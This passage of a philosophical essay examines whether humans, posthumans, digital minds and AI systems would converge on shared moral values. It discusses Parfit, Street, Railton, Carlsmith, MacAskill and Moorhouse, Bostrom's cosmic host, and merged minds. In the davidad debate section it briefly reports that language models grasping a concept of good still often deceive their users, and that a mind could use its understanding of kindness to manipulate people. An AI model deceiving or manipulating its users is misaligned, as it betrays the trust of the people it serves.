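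Smith has since tried to derive morality from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of things have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, feeds well at its host's expense. Smith thinks agents also have such a standard, and that it places every reflective agent, human or not, under the same moral requirements. In earlier papers he argued that an ideal agent would want to help others use their rational capacities and not to interfere with them. This would apply to the designed mind as much as to Ruth. It also partly answers Lu (2026), who warns in *Meta-ethics and AI* that theories built around human morality may need substantial revision before they fit an AI with an ethics of its own. But an agent seems to succeed, as an agent, by getting what it wants. The designed mind could be very good at that and care nothing for Ruth, just as a good parasite cares nothing for its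 host. Smith needs a richer idea of agency to rule this out, and someone who does not already care about others could reasonably reject that idea.

### Parfit's mountain and Street's dilemma

Derek Parfit had a more cautious hope. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would reach agreement as they do in mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that three supposedly rival theories already agree about which acts are wrong. Followers of Kant ask which principles everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Scanlon's contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared these philosophers to people climbing the same mountain from different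 sides.

Parfit's argument begins with the Kantian question of which principles everyone could rationally choose. If some set of principles would make things go best, everyone has a strong impartial reason to choose it. Some people would do better under other principles, but Parfit thought their personal reasons would never be strong enough to make the impartial choice irrational. He concluded that everyone could rationally choose the principles that make things go best, and he argued that no others meet this condition. If he is right, Kantians should accept the same principles as rule consequentialists. He also argued that nobody could reasonably reject these principles.

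The step about personal reasons depends on a judgement about how strong those reasons are. A mother whose child would die under the best principles may think that no impartial reason could make it rational for her to choose those principles. Parfit could reply that choosing them would save many other people's children, but she cannot calculate how to weigh those children's lives against her own child's.

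Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which outcomes are best. Kass and Pearce could both accept that people should follow the principles that make things go best, and still disagree about whether a world without grief is better than one with it. Parfit's theories might therefore converge on rules about lying or breaking promises while resolving almost none of the dispute about posthuman society.

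Parfit believed that people would come to hold similar views about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that if people in those conditions still disagreed deeply, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise moral truths.

Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution is a distorting influence on nearly everything people value. Natural selection favoured creatures that cared about their own survival and their children, so humans now tend to find it obvious that these things matter. A moral realist must explain how this history relates to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, evolution could have pushed people towards the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. If the realist replies that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths,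 that is a scientific claim, and a worse explanation than the simpler one that caring for children leaves more descendants whether or not it is good.

Realists often answer that evolution also gave humans a general ability to reason, which lets them do mathematics that no ancestor needed. Street replies that people who reflect on their values have to judge some of them by others, and evolution influenced them all. That seems right about where reflection starts, but it is less clear that reflection can never correct its starting points, since people sometimes use one value, such as fairness, to reject another, such as favouring their own tribe.

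Street concludes that nothing is valuable independently of beings who value things, and that what someone has reason to do follows from her own values. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people, would be making no mistake by his own standards. Parfit found such conclusions incredible. He had imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on a Monday. Parfit thought this man plainly irrational. Street replied that a truly coherent person like this would be so unlike any human that our intuitions about him are unreliable. The two philosophers are at an impasse because they agree about what the man wants but disagree about whether wanting it could be a mistake.

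### Railton's better-informed selves

In his 1986 article "Moral Realism", Peter Railton tried to ground moral facts in the natural world. He described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, so milk would make him worse and water would help. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body would want the actual Lonnie to drink water. Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want them to want. He also proposed that an act is morally right, roughly, if it would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

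This gives people with different opinions something to investigate together. Railton also suggested that societies might learn from discontent. When an arrangement neglects a group's interests, the group becomes discontented and may resist, which pushes the rules towards taking everyone into account. However, this pressure depends on the group's ability to cause trouble. Forethought points out that designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude. If servitude were still bad for these minds, society would not learn of the harm through protest.

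Sobel challenged the idea of a fully informed self in a 1994 article. To know which of several lives is best for Ruth, her adviser would have to know what it feels like to live each one. But some lives are shaped partly by what the person has never experienced. An adviser who remembers living as a thousand copies cannot also feel what it is like to have known only one body. She could forget each life before starting the next, but then she would have trouble comparing them. Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to feel better and is missing one fact about how to do it. People in a posthuman society would have to choose between very different forms of life, which is much harder.

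Railton did not claim that moral facts would motivate everybody. Someone who profits from exploiting others might understand that this is wrong yet have no good reason, given his own interests, to stop.

### Whether good experiences reveal their own value

Evolution and upbringing would matter less if minds could perceive value directly. Pearce thinks that anyone in agony knows it is bad, and anyone feeling joy may likewise know it is good. Forethought describes a view that goodness is a property of conscious experiences and that having a good experience makes a person more likely to believe it is good. Ruth, Daniel and the designed mind might then discover the same highest form of happiness by trying it. If the best world is also the one with the most wellbeing, people who only wanted to improve their own lives might create much of that wellbeing by accident.

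This argument has an advantage over Smith's because it gives very different minds the same thing to discover. But its main premise rests on introspection, and philosophers explain the same feelings in other ways. Someone persuaded by Street could say that agony seems bad because animals evolved to avoid whatever causes it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a further reason for doubt. He imagines a bliss machine whose users regularly come out believing that time in the machine is the highest good. They may have learned something that nobody outside can understand, or the machine may have trained their brains with a strong reward, and the two could feel the same to them.

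The most valuable experiences might also be impossible for present people to have. A bat could not know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and Ruth might have to stop being Ruth to feel what the designed mind feels. If so, self-interest would give her no reason to bring such experiences about. And even if feeling bliss does show that it is good, other things could still be good too. Kass could try the machine, agree that it was wonderful, and still think that courage and grief belong in a good life.

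### Why a small disagreement could be costly

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the value humanity could achieve. They therefore think that even people who agree about most things might lose almost everything they care about in one another's ideal worlds.

They give human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means about as good as the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" at least 0.9.

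They then imagine what many people would call paradise: a hundred billion happy people live almost as they please, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Someone who mainly cares that people can live as they like may value this future at more than 0.5. But on some moral views it would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, because it leaves billions of galaxies unused. Other futures could go wrong by giving digital minds too few rights, or so many that they outvoted everyone who cared about human values. A society might even ban the most valuable experiences, as governments now ban many drugs.

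MacAskill (2025) illustrates the danger with a simple model in *Better Futures*, a collection that includes the same essay. In the model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each given a random score between 0 and 1. Each score averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03. The best one in a thousand futures reaches about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures are at least half that good. A single very low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future, much as severe chronic pain can ruin the life of someone with money, friends and a good job.

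The result depends heavily on multiplying the five scores. With averaging, complete failure on one would remove at most a fifth of the possible value. Multiplying makes sense for some combinations, since a vast population adds nothing if nobody in it is conscious, but it less clearly makes sense for others. A world with plenty of happiness and little variety might be worse than one with both, but it does not seem nearly worthless. The scores may also rise and fall together, because a society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably be careful about other things.

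MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument does not depend on the model. On a linear view, twice the resources can always produce twice the value, so a future is mostly great only if it uses most of the available resources in almost exactly the right way. Suppose two people both want to fill the galaxies with happiness but disagree about which kind of mind is happiest. If each thinks the other's preferred kind of mind produces only 5% as much happiness from the same energy, each will think the other's utopia wastes 95% of what was possible, even though their philosophies may be closer than those of any two people alive today.

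A bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling, may be easier to satisfy than a linear one, because a modest future might already come close to the ceiling. MacAskill argues that this depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution would be so small by comparison that each equal addition to it would be worth nearly the same amount, making the view almost linear in practice.

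The narrow-target claim is therefore fairly secure for people with linear views, and much less so for everyone else. Its proponents admit that it isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who finds that absurd in effect holds values that are easier to satisfy. A contributor to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* also points out that a future that reached a tiny fraction of its potential could still be vastly better than the present, with real joy and freedom.

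### The hedonist and the preference theorist

If only a narrow range of futures would be great, future people will probably have to aim for one to reach it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how likely this is to happen through "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power reach the correct view of what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it. They assume reasonably good conditions, meaning that nothing such as an early lock-in stops people from creating a great future if they want to. If convergence would happen under these conditions, even a dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future, since the dictator would discover the right values and act on them. A surprising number of their early readers believed this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not.

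They use two theories of wellbeing to explain why present agreement is misleading. A hedonist thinks a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences and little suffering, while a preference theorist thinks it goes well if the person gets what she wants. If the two ran a hospital together, they would rarely disagree. Curing a child's malaria prevents suffering and lets her go to school and play football, as she wants. Both value health only as a means to what they consider good in itself.

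Suppose the two now have the technology to design minds. The hedonist removes worry and boredom, then ambition, then anything else that interrupts pleasure, until each mind is uniformly blissful and wants almost nothing. The preference theorist builds minds with many strong desires and makes sure they all come true, even if this brings the minds little pleasure. Each may now see the other's improvements as damage. Their principles have not changed since they worked at the hospital, where they agreed because they could do little beyond meeting needs that both theories recognised.

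This example shows that agreement about health, money and education is weak evidence of agreement about ultimate aims. It does not show that the disagreement would survive reflection, because one of the two might persuade the other before they built anything. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If their paths differ by one degree, the gap grows from 17 centimetres to about 1.7 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If they were walking down opposite sides of a valley, they could start far apart and meet at the bottom. The two sides disagree about whether reflection draws people's ethical views together in this way.

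Better advice might help people reach moral agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, and that it would expose many factual mistakes and bad arguments. But people could limit what their advisers may question, as politicians do when they choose advisers who share their outlook, or they could ignore the results. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after centuries of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. A wiser simulated self might also fail to convince the original person, even with time to explain, much as a modern visitor would struggle to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

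Greater wealth might also make people more altruistic, since even selfish people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force but note that billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion, give away only about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. People with advanced technology could also find endless selfish uses for money, such as living longer in bliss, making more copies of themselves or collecting galaxies. Patient altruists might gradually own more by saving while others spend, but patient fanatics could do the same.

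### If there is a moral truth

Convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because there would be one moral truth for everyone to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that finding it would be enough. They expect the correct moral view to seem very strange, even alien, to most people, and to require things far from what those people want. People who suspected this could choose not to learn it, as many now avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. Others might learn it but, like the amoralist, not be motivated to act on it.

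There could be a gap between moral truth and motivation whether or not a moral belief can move a person by itself, but any estimate of its size is a guess. People can avoid a lecture about charity because they already know roughly what the speaker will say, but it is harder to avoid a truth that nobody has imagined. Children might learn such a truth at school before they had any interests to protect. Once enough people believed it, they could also reward others for acting on it, so even people who felt no moral motivation might do so.

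The claim that the moral truth would be alien is also hard to reconcile with how many realists say people discover it. Parfit relied on careful intuitions about particular cases. If those intuitions are a good guide, the truth could still surprise people, as parts of physics do, but it should not be completely foreign to those intuitions. If they are a bad guide, a realist has to explain how anyone could recognise the truth at all, which Street's dilemma makes difficult. The realist branch is therefore weakest in its prediction of how strange and unwelcome the truth will be, since nobody can check that without already knowing the truth.

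### If there is no moral truth

On the simplest antirealist view that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, one outcome is better than another from a person's perspective if that person prefers it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone else came to share that person's present preferences. This is very unlikely, if only because people tend to care more about their own hunger than about other people's.

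A more sophisticated antirealist says that what matters for Ruth is what an idealised Ruth would prefer. People could then agree on reflection if their idealised selves all wanted the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely, because ethics has many "free parameters", questions that logic and facts leave open. Even if Ruth and Daniel both became classical utilitarians, they would still have to decide what counts as happiness, which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which of an enormous range of possible experiences are best, including kinds that no one has yet had. If they were not utilitarians, they would also have to decide whether beauty or nature matters apart from anyone's happiness, how to weigh different goods against each other, and how quickly more of a good thing stops adding value. On the antirealist view, no fact about an experience settles how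 valuable it is, so Ruth and Daniel would agree only if shared human preferences led them both to the same answer out of a vast number of possibilities.

Partial agreement may not help. If Ruth and Daniel had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten unrelated questions, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. But moral questions are related, and someone who decides that only experience matters has already answered several others. People with similar brains may also share leanings that the facts don't require, just as most people like sweet food although no argument requires it. And someone whose values are easy to satisfy could live with different answers to many of the questions. The argument is convincing against exact agreement among all possible minds but much weaker against rough agreement among humans. Whether rough agreement is enough depends on the narrow-target claim.

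The method of idealisation also involves choices. When two of Ruth's values conflict, she needs a way to decide which one gives way. She might trust simple theories over her intuitions about particular cases, or do the opposite. She must also decide which arguments should persuade her and how far she is willing to let her values move from where they began. If there were one correct method, everyone might be able to use it, but antirealists, who reject objective moral truths, will find it hard to believe that any way of forming values is objectively correct.

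### Carlsmith's many possible selves

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith asked whether even one person has a single set of idealised values. If a machine had a fixed goal written into its code, it would be easy to say what a better-informed version of it would want, because anyone could look up the goal and work out how to achieve it. Humans instead have a jumble of desires, habits and principles, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something orderly. So nobody can test a method of idealisation by checking that it preserves a person's real values, because the method is meant to determine what those values are.

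Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light reflecting off tiny machines. It admits that the patterns are probably not conscious and can only say that they are a bit like happiness. When Carlsmith leans towards creating a world of happy puppies instead, the being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no independent fact that would settle whether the being has understood something precious or has become a stranger to him with odd tastes.

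He considers three ways to choose a method of idealisation. The first is to use the same method for everyone, such as giving each person all the facts. But facts alone do not tell people how to resolve conflicts between their values, and learning the facts in a different order might produce a different person. The second is to use whichever method the person now prefers. But people may be as torn about methods as they are about everything else, and someone might prefer a method that locks in a mistake. The third is to use the method that their idealised self would choose, but that is circular, because identifying the idealised self already requires a method. The idealised self might also approve of a bad method, just as a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

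This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will produce agreement, because someone must choose which of many possible idealised Ruths and Daniels to consult before asking whether they would agree. It also affects proposals for an AI to carry out what humanity would want on reflection, such as coherent extrapolated volition. Carlsmith allows that the many versions of a person may agree about a good deal. For example, hardly any versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. His argument shows that idealisation involves a choice, but not how much difference the choice would make. He concludes that people cannot simply discover their true values by predicting what a wiser self would value, and must partly decide what to care about.

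### Whether many minds would find the same good

Those who expect convergence can accept much of this and still think that reflection tends to lead people toward agreement. People often change their minds for reasons that their earlier selves would have found persuasive. They also tend to give more weight to the views of someone who has thought about a problem for years, even someone from a different culture. This would be puzzling if values were as arbitrary as favourite colours. If reflection brings humans from distant cultures closer to agreement, it may also do so beyond the human species.

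A less hopeful explanation is that people's moral views converge because people share a biology, copy one another and need to cooperate. A society that cared only about making paperclips and one that cared only about making staples would probably both forbid theft, because theft slows production. They could discuss property law respectfully and still never agree on what their factories should make. Human morality may be a similar mixture of rules that almost any society needs and aims that only some minds happen to have.

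MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that humans converging with each other but not with aliens or AIs is the least likely of the possibilities. In their Forethought essay, they argue that human nature is too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target, so anything that could would have to come from the world itself and would probably affect other minds too. This follows if convergence must be exact. If rough agreement is enough, a shared human nature might produce it, and the familiar view that humans would agree with each other more than with machines remains plausible.

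The researcher davidad makes a stronger claim in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether good is a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different minds would form because it is an efficient way to understand the world. Trees are a plausible example, since almost any mind that studied a forest would find the concept useful. Davidad thinks leading language models grasped the concept of good sometime between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On this account, the most efficient way for a system to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then find more coherent versions of them, which improves its concept of good along with the rest.

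The other speaker answers that neither humans nor language models have found such a concept. Human moral judgement works fairly well in familiar situations but fails badly outside them, and models contradict themselves when a question is rephrased. The two soon disagree about hard cases. Davidad says that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, while the other speaker says that it has weight for many people and would dislike seeing anyone count it as almost nothing. Davidad could fairly reply that people can share a concept and still misapply it, as students who understand calculus make mistakes in exams. But davidad also reports regaining confidence in a natural concept of good after long conversations with language models. These models learned from human writing and adapt to the person they are talking to, so they are weak evidence of what an independent mind would discover.

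Even if every mind could understand the same concept of good, some might not care about it. Davidad accepts that a system can be strategically capable without being moral, and that models that have grasped this concept still often deceive their users. A mind could know exactly what people mean by kindness and use that knowledge to manipulate them. The natural-concept argument therefore makes shared understanding more plausible than shared motivation.

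In a short summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve about 5–10% of its potential value, and much of that estimate rests on the hope that people who still disagree will trade with one another. He and Moorhouse nevertheless recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence were possible. Suppose minds do not converge and a woman holds a billionth of all the power in the world. Multiplying her share by a hundred would gain her roughly a millionth of the value she could achieve by controlling everything. If minds do converge, and the future is likely to reach 10% of its potential, she could gain as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. This may be a good reason for her to care more about humanity's survival than about her own power, but it does not make convergence more likely.

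## Whether very different kinds of mind could share norms or merge

Smith, Parfit and Railton mostly started from human beings and asked where more thought would lead them. A posthuman or designed mind might start with experiences no human has had, and perhaps with no fixed number of selves. One response is that people cannot yet say much about what such minds would value. Another is that advanced minds may already share rules, and a third is that separate minds could merge.

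### Judging posthumans before they exist

*The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) describes a problem that Roden calls the posthuman impasse. People whose technology might produce posthumans have a duty to work out whether the results would be good or bad, since they would be partly responsible for them. But posthumans might think and feel so differently that no present human could tell whether their lives were worth living. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up, and they convert inhabited planets into something more productive. Stross could decide as the author that this world was dreadful, but people who met real posthumans would have to make that judgment themselves.

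Roden defines posthumans by their independence, and they need not be better than humans in any way. Humans live in a network of languages, laws, cities, animals and machines that depend on one another. A phone belongs to the network because it needs people to build and charge it. Roden uses the term "disconnection" for a technical change that lets something function and reproduce outside the network. Anything that disconnects is posthuman, and so are its descendants. Daniel's copies would not qualify while they relied on human engineers, but they would if they built their own computers and ran their own power plants. Roden also imagines minds that share thoughts directly, lose the ability to form beliefs in sentences, and gain some ability that nobody has a word for.

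Many different technologies could lead to disconnection, and Roden argues that its morally important features would emerge only during the process. Similarly, nobody in the nineteenth century could have predicted the effects of modern computing from Boole's and Frege's work on formal logic. Once a disconnection had happened, people could study it and predict others of the same kind. They might even create go-betweens able to think in both human and posthuman ways. Roden concludes that people who want to evaluate posthumans have an interest in making them, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

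People can have a duty to evaluate posthumans even if they cannot do so in advance, just as a juror who does not know whether the defendant is guilty has a duty to hear the evidence. Roden is in effect asking people to get the evidence by bringing posthumans about, but this does not follow from the duty. People have that duty only because someone may bring posthumans about, so it cannot itself be a reason to do so. A couple who might have a child should think about the life it would have, but they don't need to have the child to find out. An evaluation is also most useful before the decision, and Roden's would come after the new beings could live and reproduce on their own.

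To the objection that caution should come first, Roden replies that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving technology up. A milder rule would forbid a technology only if there were some evidence of harm, and he thinks this evidence could not exist until the technology was almost ready to cause disconnection. That supports a smaller step than he recommends. People could develop the technology to that point, assess it, and stop if they disliked it, provided they recognised the point and everybody stopped.

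Ruth can also predict some things from the definition. She can expect independent beings to take an interest in the solar plant, even though she cannot know what they would find beautiful. She and Daniel could agree on limits before either knew anything else about the newcomers.

The first artificial minds may be less foreign than Roden's posthumans. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from text that humans wrote. Heylighen calls these acquired preferences rather than inherent values. Living things must keep themselves going or die, and natural selection gave them a drive to do so, whereas a language model has no such need and takes its goals from its users. If this is right, such a system would have no interests of its own to set aside when it agreed with people. The argument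 would not cover a system that had to obtain its own electricity and copied itself when it succeeded, because selection would then favour copies that looked after themselves. Learning from humans also doesn't settle which human values a system will apply, since human writing includes the conflicting views of Kass and Pearce.

### Minds that split and recombine

Even if Ruth understood Daniel's copies perfectly, her moral rules might not fit them. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, points out that human ethics developed when people knew of only one species with advanced language and culture, whose members each had a single body. He compares human ethics to a physics that works for medium-sized objects at everyday speeds but may fail badly for galaxies or atoms.

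His most troublesome example is a "fission-fusion monster". On Monday it is one person. On Tuesday it makes a thousand copies of itself, and on Wednesday they recombine into one person who remembers what all of them did. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the copies leave to lead lives of their own. If every copy gets a vote, the monster can divide just before an election and win it. If all the copies must share one vote and one income, dividing brings no extra votes, but the 200 who want separate lives become poor and nearly voteless. They could escape this by merging back, but for them that might be like a death sentence.

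The state could make new copies wait ten years for a vote, but Schwitzgebel also imagines minds that live through a thousand years of experience in a single day. A copy like that would experience the wait as more than three and a half million years. There may also be no correct number of voters. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue for the claim in their title, *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*. If they are right, nobody could say how many people were in Daniel's computer halfway through a merger, and a rule that begins by counting people could not be applied.

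A newer draft by Schwitzgebel, *Strange Intelligence*, compares this creature with the better-known "utility monster", which benefits enormously from harming others. A society that tries to maximise total benefit would have to let the utility monster do so. Giving everybody an equal share would protect against the utility monster, but would reward the creature that divides.

The usual reasons for valuing humans could also stop applying to the same beings. Humans seem to exceed all other animals in depth of feeling, in reasoning, and in activities such as friendship and art, so nobody has had to decide which of these matters most. A designed mind might reason brilliantly but feel almost nothing, or feel immense pleasure but be unable to reason. People who all support human rights today could then disagree completely about that mind's rights, much as the hedonist and the preference theorist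 agreed on how to run a hospital but disagreed once they had the power to do more.

Schwitzgebel hopes that ethics will adapt as physics did. But physicists learned from experiments where the old theory failed, and there may be no comparable test of who deserves a vote. Company law may be a better precedent. Companies often split and merge, and courts decide which successor owes the old company's debts. Similar rules could determine which of Daniel's copies must keep a promise he made before he divided. They could not settle when it is acceptable to make a copy merge, because a company that disappears in a merger loses no life of its own.

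*Eigenism* (2026) tries to rebuild ethics around the idea that identity comes in degrees. A mind survives, on this view, to the extent that its pattern of information continues, so an upgrade may be anything from ordinary growth to replacement. This gives a sensible answer when a person changes a little, but it is less help in deciding how to share power, because a thousand exact copies of a person would each continue that person's whole pattern.

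### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that Ruth, Daniel and the designed mind may be joining a society that already has rules, rather than making up their own. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, a god, or the people running a simulation in which humans live. He considers a host likely mainly because there are so many ways one could exist. For example, if the universe is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

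The members of the host might share norms even if they started with different values. Societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might all develop in the same direction. Bostrom does not think humanity's failure to agree so far is strong evidence against this, because technology will change the conditions so much. Civilisations might also meet and work out rules as nations do, or adjust their behaviour to what they expect of one another. Even two enemies might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop fighting.

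Newcomers could respect such norms out of self-interest, since the host might be able to affect them, now or later. They could also have ordinary moral reasons to defer. If passengers sharing a sleeping compartment on a train have asked for the window to stay open, another passenger who is strong enough to close it should probably leave it open. A third reason is that, if moral truths do not depend on anyone's wishes, beings who know far more than humans about everything else are probably better at finding them.

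The train example works because the other passengers are present and have asked for something, whereas nobody has heard from the host. The argument from superior knowledge would become powerful if the host's members had reached the same moral views despite very different histories. Street's worry about evolution applies to every evolved species, but the distortions should differ between species, so agreement among them would be much better evidence than agreement among humans. That agreement still would not help anyone who did not know what the members had agreed on.

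Bostrom (2022) suggests in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. He treats a community's moral norms as the patterns of praise and blame it would have after correcting obvious mistakes. Suppose community A thinks everyone should favour only A's members, and neighbouring community B thinks everyone should favour only B's. If one view would prevail once both communities had corrected their mistakes, Bostrom would call it right. If neither would, he would call both wrong, and he thinks communities that have to deal with each other should work out norms they can share. He conjectures that human norms sit within cosmic norms as small communities exist within larger ones.

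This would provide a single shared path without requiring moral truths that are independent of every mind. But powerful members have more influence over norms, so they would have more say in what is right. Bostrom recognises the danger to the weak and answers that norms may protect them anyway, for instance because one part of an elite needs the public's support against another. That has often happened among humans, but Daniel can manufacture his own supporters, so he would have less need of Ruth's support.

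Since nobody knows what the cosmic norms are, Bostrom recommends humility. He thinks people should try to make any superintelligence a good cosmic citizen that cooperates, respects the host's norms and does not push its own interests too hard. Influence over the norms might be allocated per person, per civilisation or even per joule of free energy, and newcomers should not insist on whichever rule seems fairest to them. Newcomers might still be free to use some resources as they like. Humans should find this arrangement easier to accept than some other minds would, because most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

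Such norms may also be easier to accept early. Bostrom observes that some prudential reasons for following moral norms depend on uncertainty, so a better-informed humanity could lose them. For example, someone who does not know whether they will end up strong or weak has a selfish reason to support protection for the weak. If they learn that they are strong, they lose that reason and need a moral one to keep supporting it.

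Much of this advice would make sense even if there were no host. Ruth has reason enough to leave room for other values because Daniel and the designed mind are her neighbors. The advice about AI depends far more on the host existing. Bostrom argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence and may dislike delays that could stop them from ever doing so. Anyone in a hurry to build it could claim the host's support without anybody being able to check the claim.

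### Where a cosmic norm could fail to form

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique from March 2026, orders Bostrom's assumptions so that each depends on the ones before it. Advanced minds must be rational in some shared sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and they must have stable preferences about the universe at large. Some of those preferences must give humans a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

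Each step in this argument could fail. Octopuses are intelligent and well adapted to their surroundings, and aliens might be too without having any concept of obligation. Other civilisations might not want to influence anybody. They might hide for fear of attack, or stay dormant for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. If most advanced civilisations stay out of the host, there is less reason to treat its preferences as binding. A superintelligence may also be unable to work out by reasoning alone whether the host exists, and might need to detect a signal.

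The same critique distinguishes norms that arise through contact, through influence and through correlated reasoning. Civilisations in contact could develop norms as people do, by dealing with each other repeatedly and remembering who cheated. This fails if one side is much stronger, because a rule it can impose almost effortlessly is domination, not a norm. Distance also makes it harder for norms to develop. If two civilisations are a hundred light years apart, a question and its answer take 200 years, so they would have few chances to build trust and might be able to check each other's promises only near the border.

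A civilisation could instead try to influence regions it does not control, as a powerful country shapes its neighbours' policies without governing them. It would do this only if influence took fewer resources than conquest. Both sides would also have to believe promises that might take centuries to keep, and a civilisation can change a great deal in that time.

Cooperation through correlated reasoning requires no contact. Suppose two prisoners are in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both will do better if they both stay loyal than if they both betray. If they think almost exactly alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, which gives each a reason to stay loyal. Civilisations that could never exchange a message might cooperate on the same basis. Many philosophers reject this reasoning even for prisoners who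 think identically, because one prisoner's choice does not cause the other's. Even if the reasoning is sound, it gets weaker as the minds become less alike, since a very different mind may make decisions by a different method. It therefore helps Ruth and the designed mind least, although they have the most to disagree about.

The critique, whose author has also tested how AI models reason about cosmic norms, still proposes a short list of norms that many cooperative minds might accept. These minds would keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, reduce extreme suffering first, cooperate with minds whose choices are linked to theirs, and avoid irreversible mistakes. Accuracy and caution are useful for almost any goal. The rule about suffering is harder to justify to a mind that cannot suffer, and it seems closer to Pearce's view than to a universal norm.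 The author also asks whether a world that followed the whole list would be worth living in, since it might have no friendship, play or discovery. If only a narrow range of futures would be great, such minimal norms could prevent disasters and still leave nearly everyone's hopes unmet.

### Merging into one mind

Minds that cannot agree on norms might try to become a single mind. Bernal wondered whether linked humans would fuse into one intelligence or form many. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, argues that joining a hivemind could be good for people. In their broad sense of the word, people form a hivemind when together they make up a further agent with some moral importance of its own, as a couple or a company may. In their narrow sense, people have dissolved into the collective, and no separate people remain who matter apart from it. Danaher and Petersen think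 the difference is one of degree.

They also distinguish two kinds of unity. Minds have rational unity if they share beliefs, desires and plans closely enough to act as one agent. They have phenomenological unity if they share experiences, in some sense seeing or feeling the same thing. A well-run company acts on one plan even though its employees have different experiences. A grandmother who watched a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes would share the parent's experience but might still oppose the parent's plans for the child, so sharing experiences doesn't necessarily resolve a disagreement.

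Danaher and Petersen try to make readers more open to merging minds by pointing out how far moral views have changed since the late 1700s, when many European men accepted slavery. They argue that the Western focus on the individual is fairly recent, so people should be willing to question it. People could also move away from it gradually, first with implants that send a thought to a spouse and later with direct links between brains. Merging might allow greater intimacy, solve problems too large for any one person, and make people impartial by leaving them no separate self to favour. It might also let part of a person outlive the body.

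The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people have to think of themselves as single agents because each has one body, which needs one plan of action. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could remove this necessity by joining bodies. A second objection is that communist regimes have already sacrificed millions of individuals to the group. They answer that those regimes used force and were not trying to create a group mind. Their proposal requires consent, and they suggest people try moderate forms before doing anything irreversible. But they accept that joining a narrow hivemind may be like consensual euthanasia, because the self would end even though some of its experience carried on.

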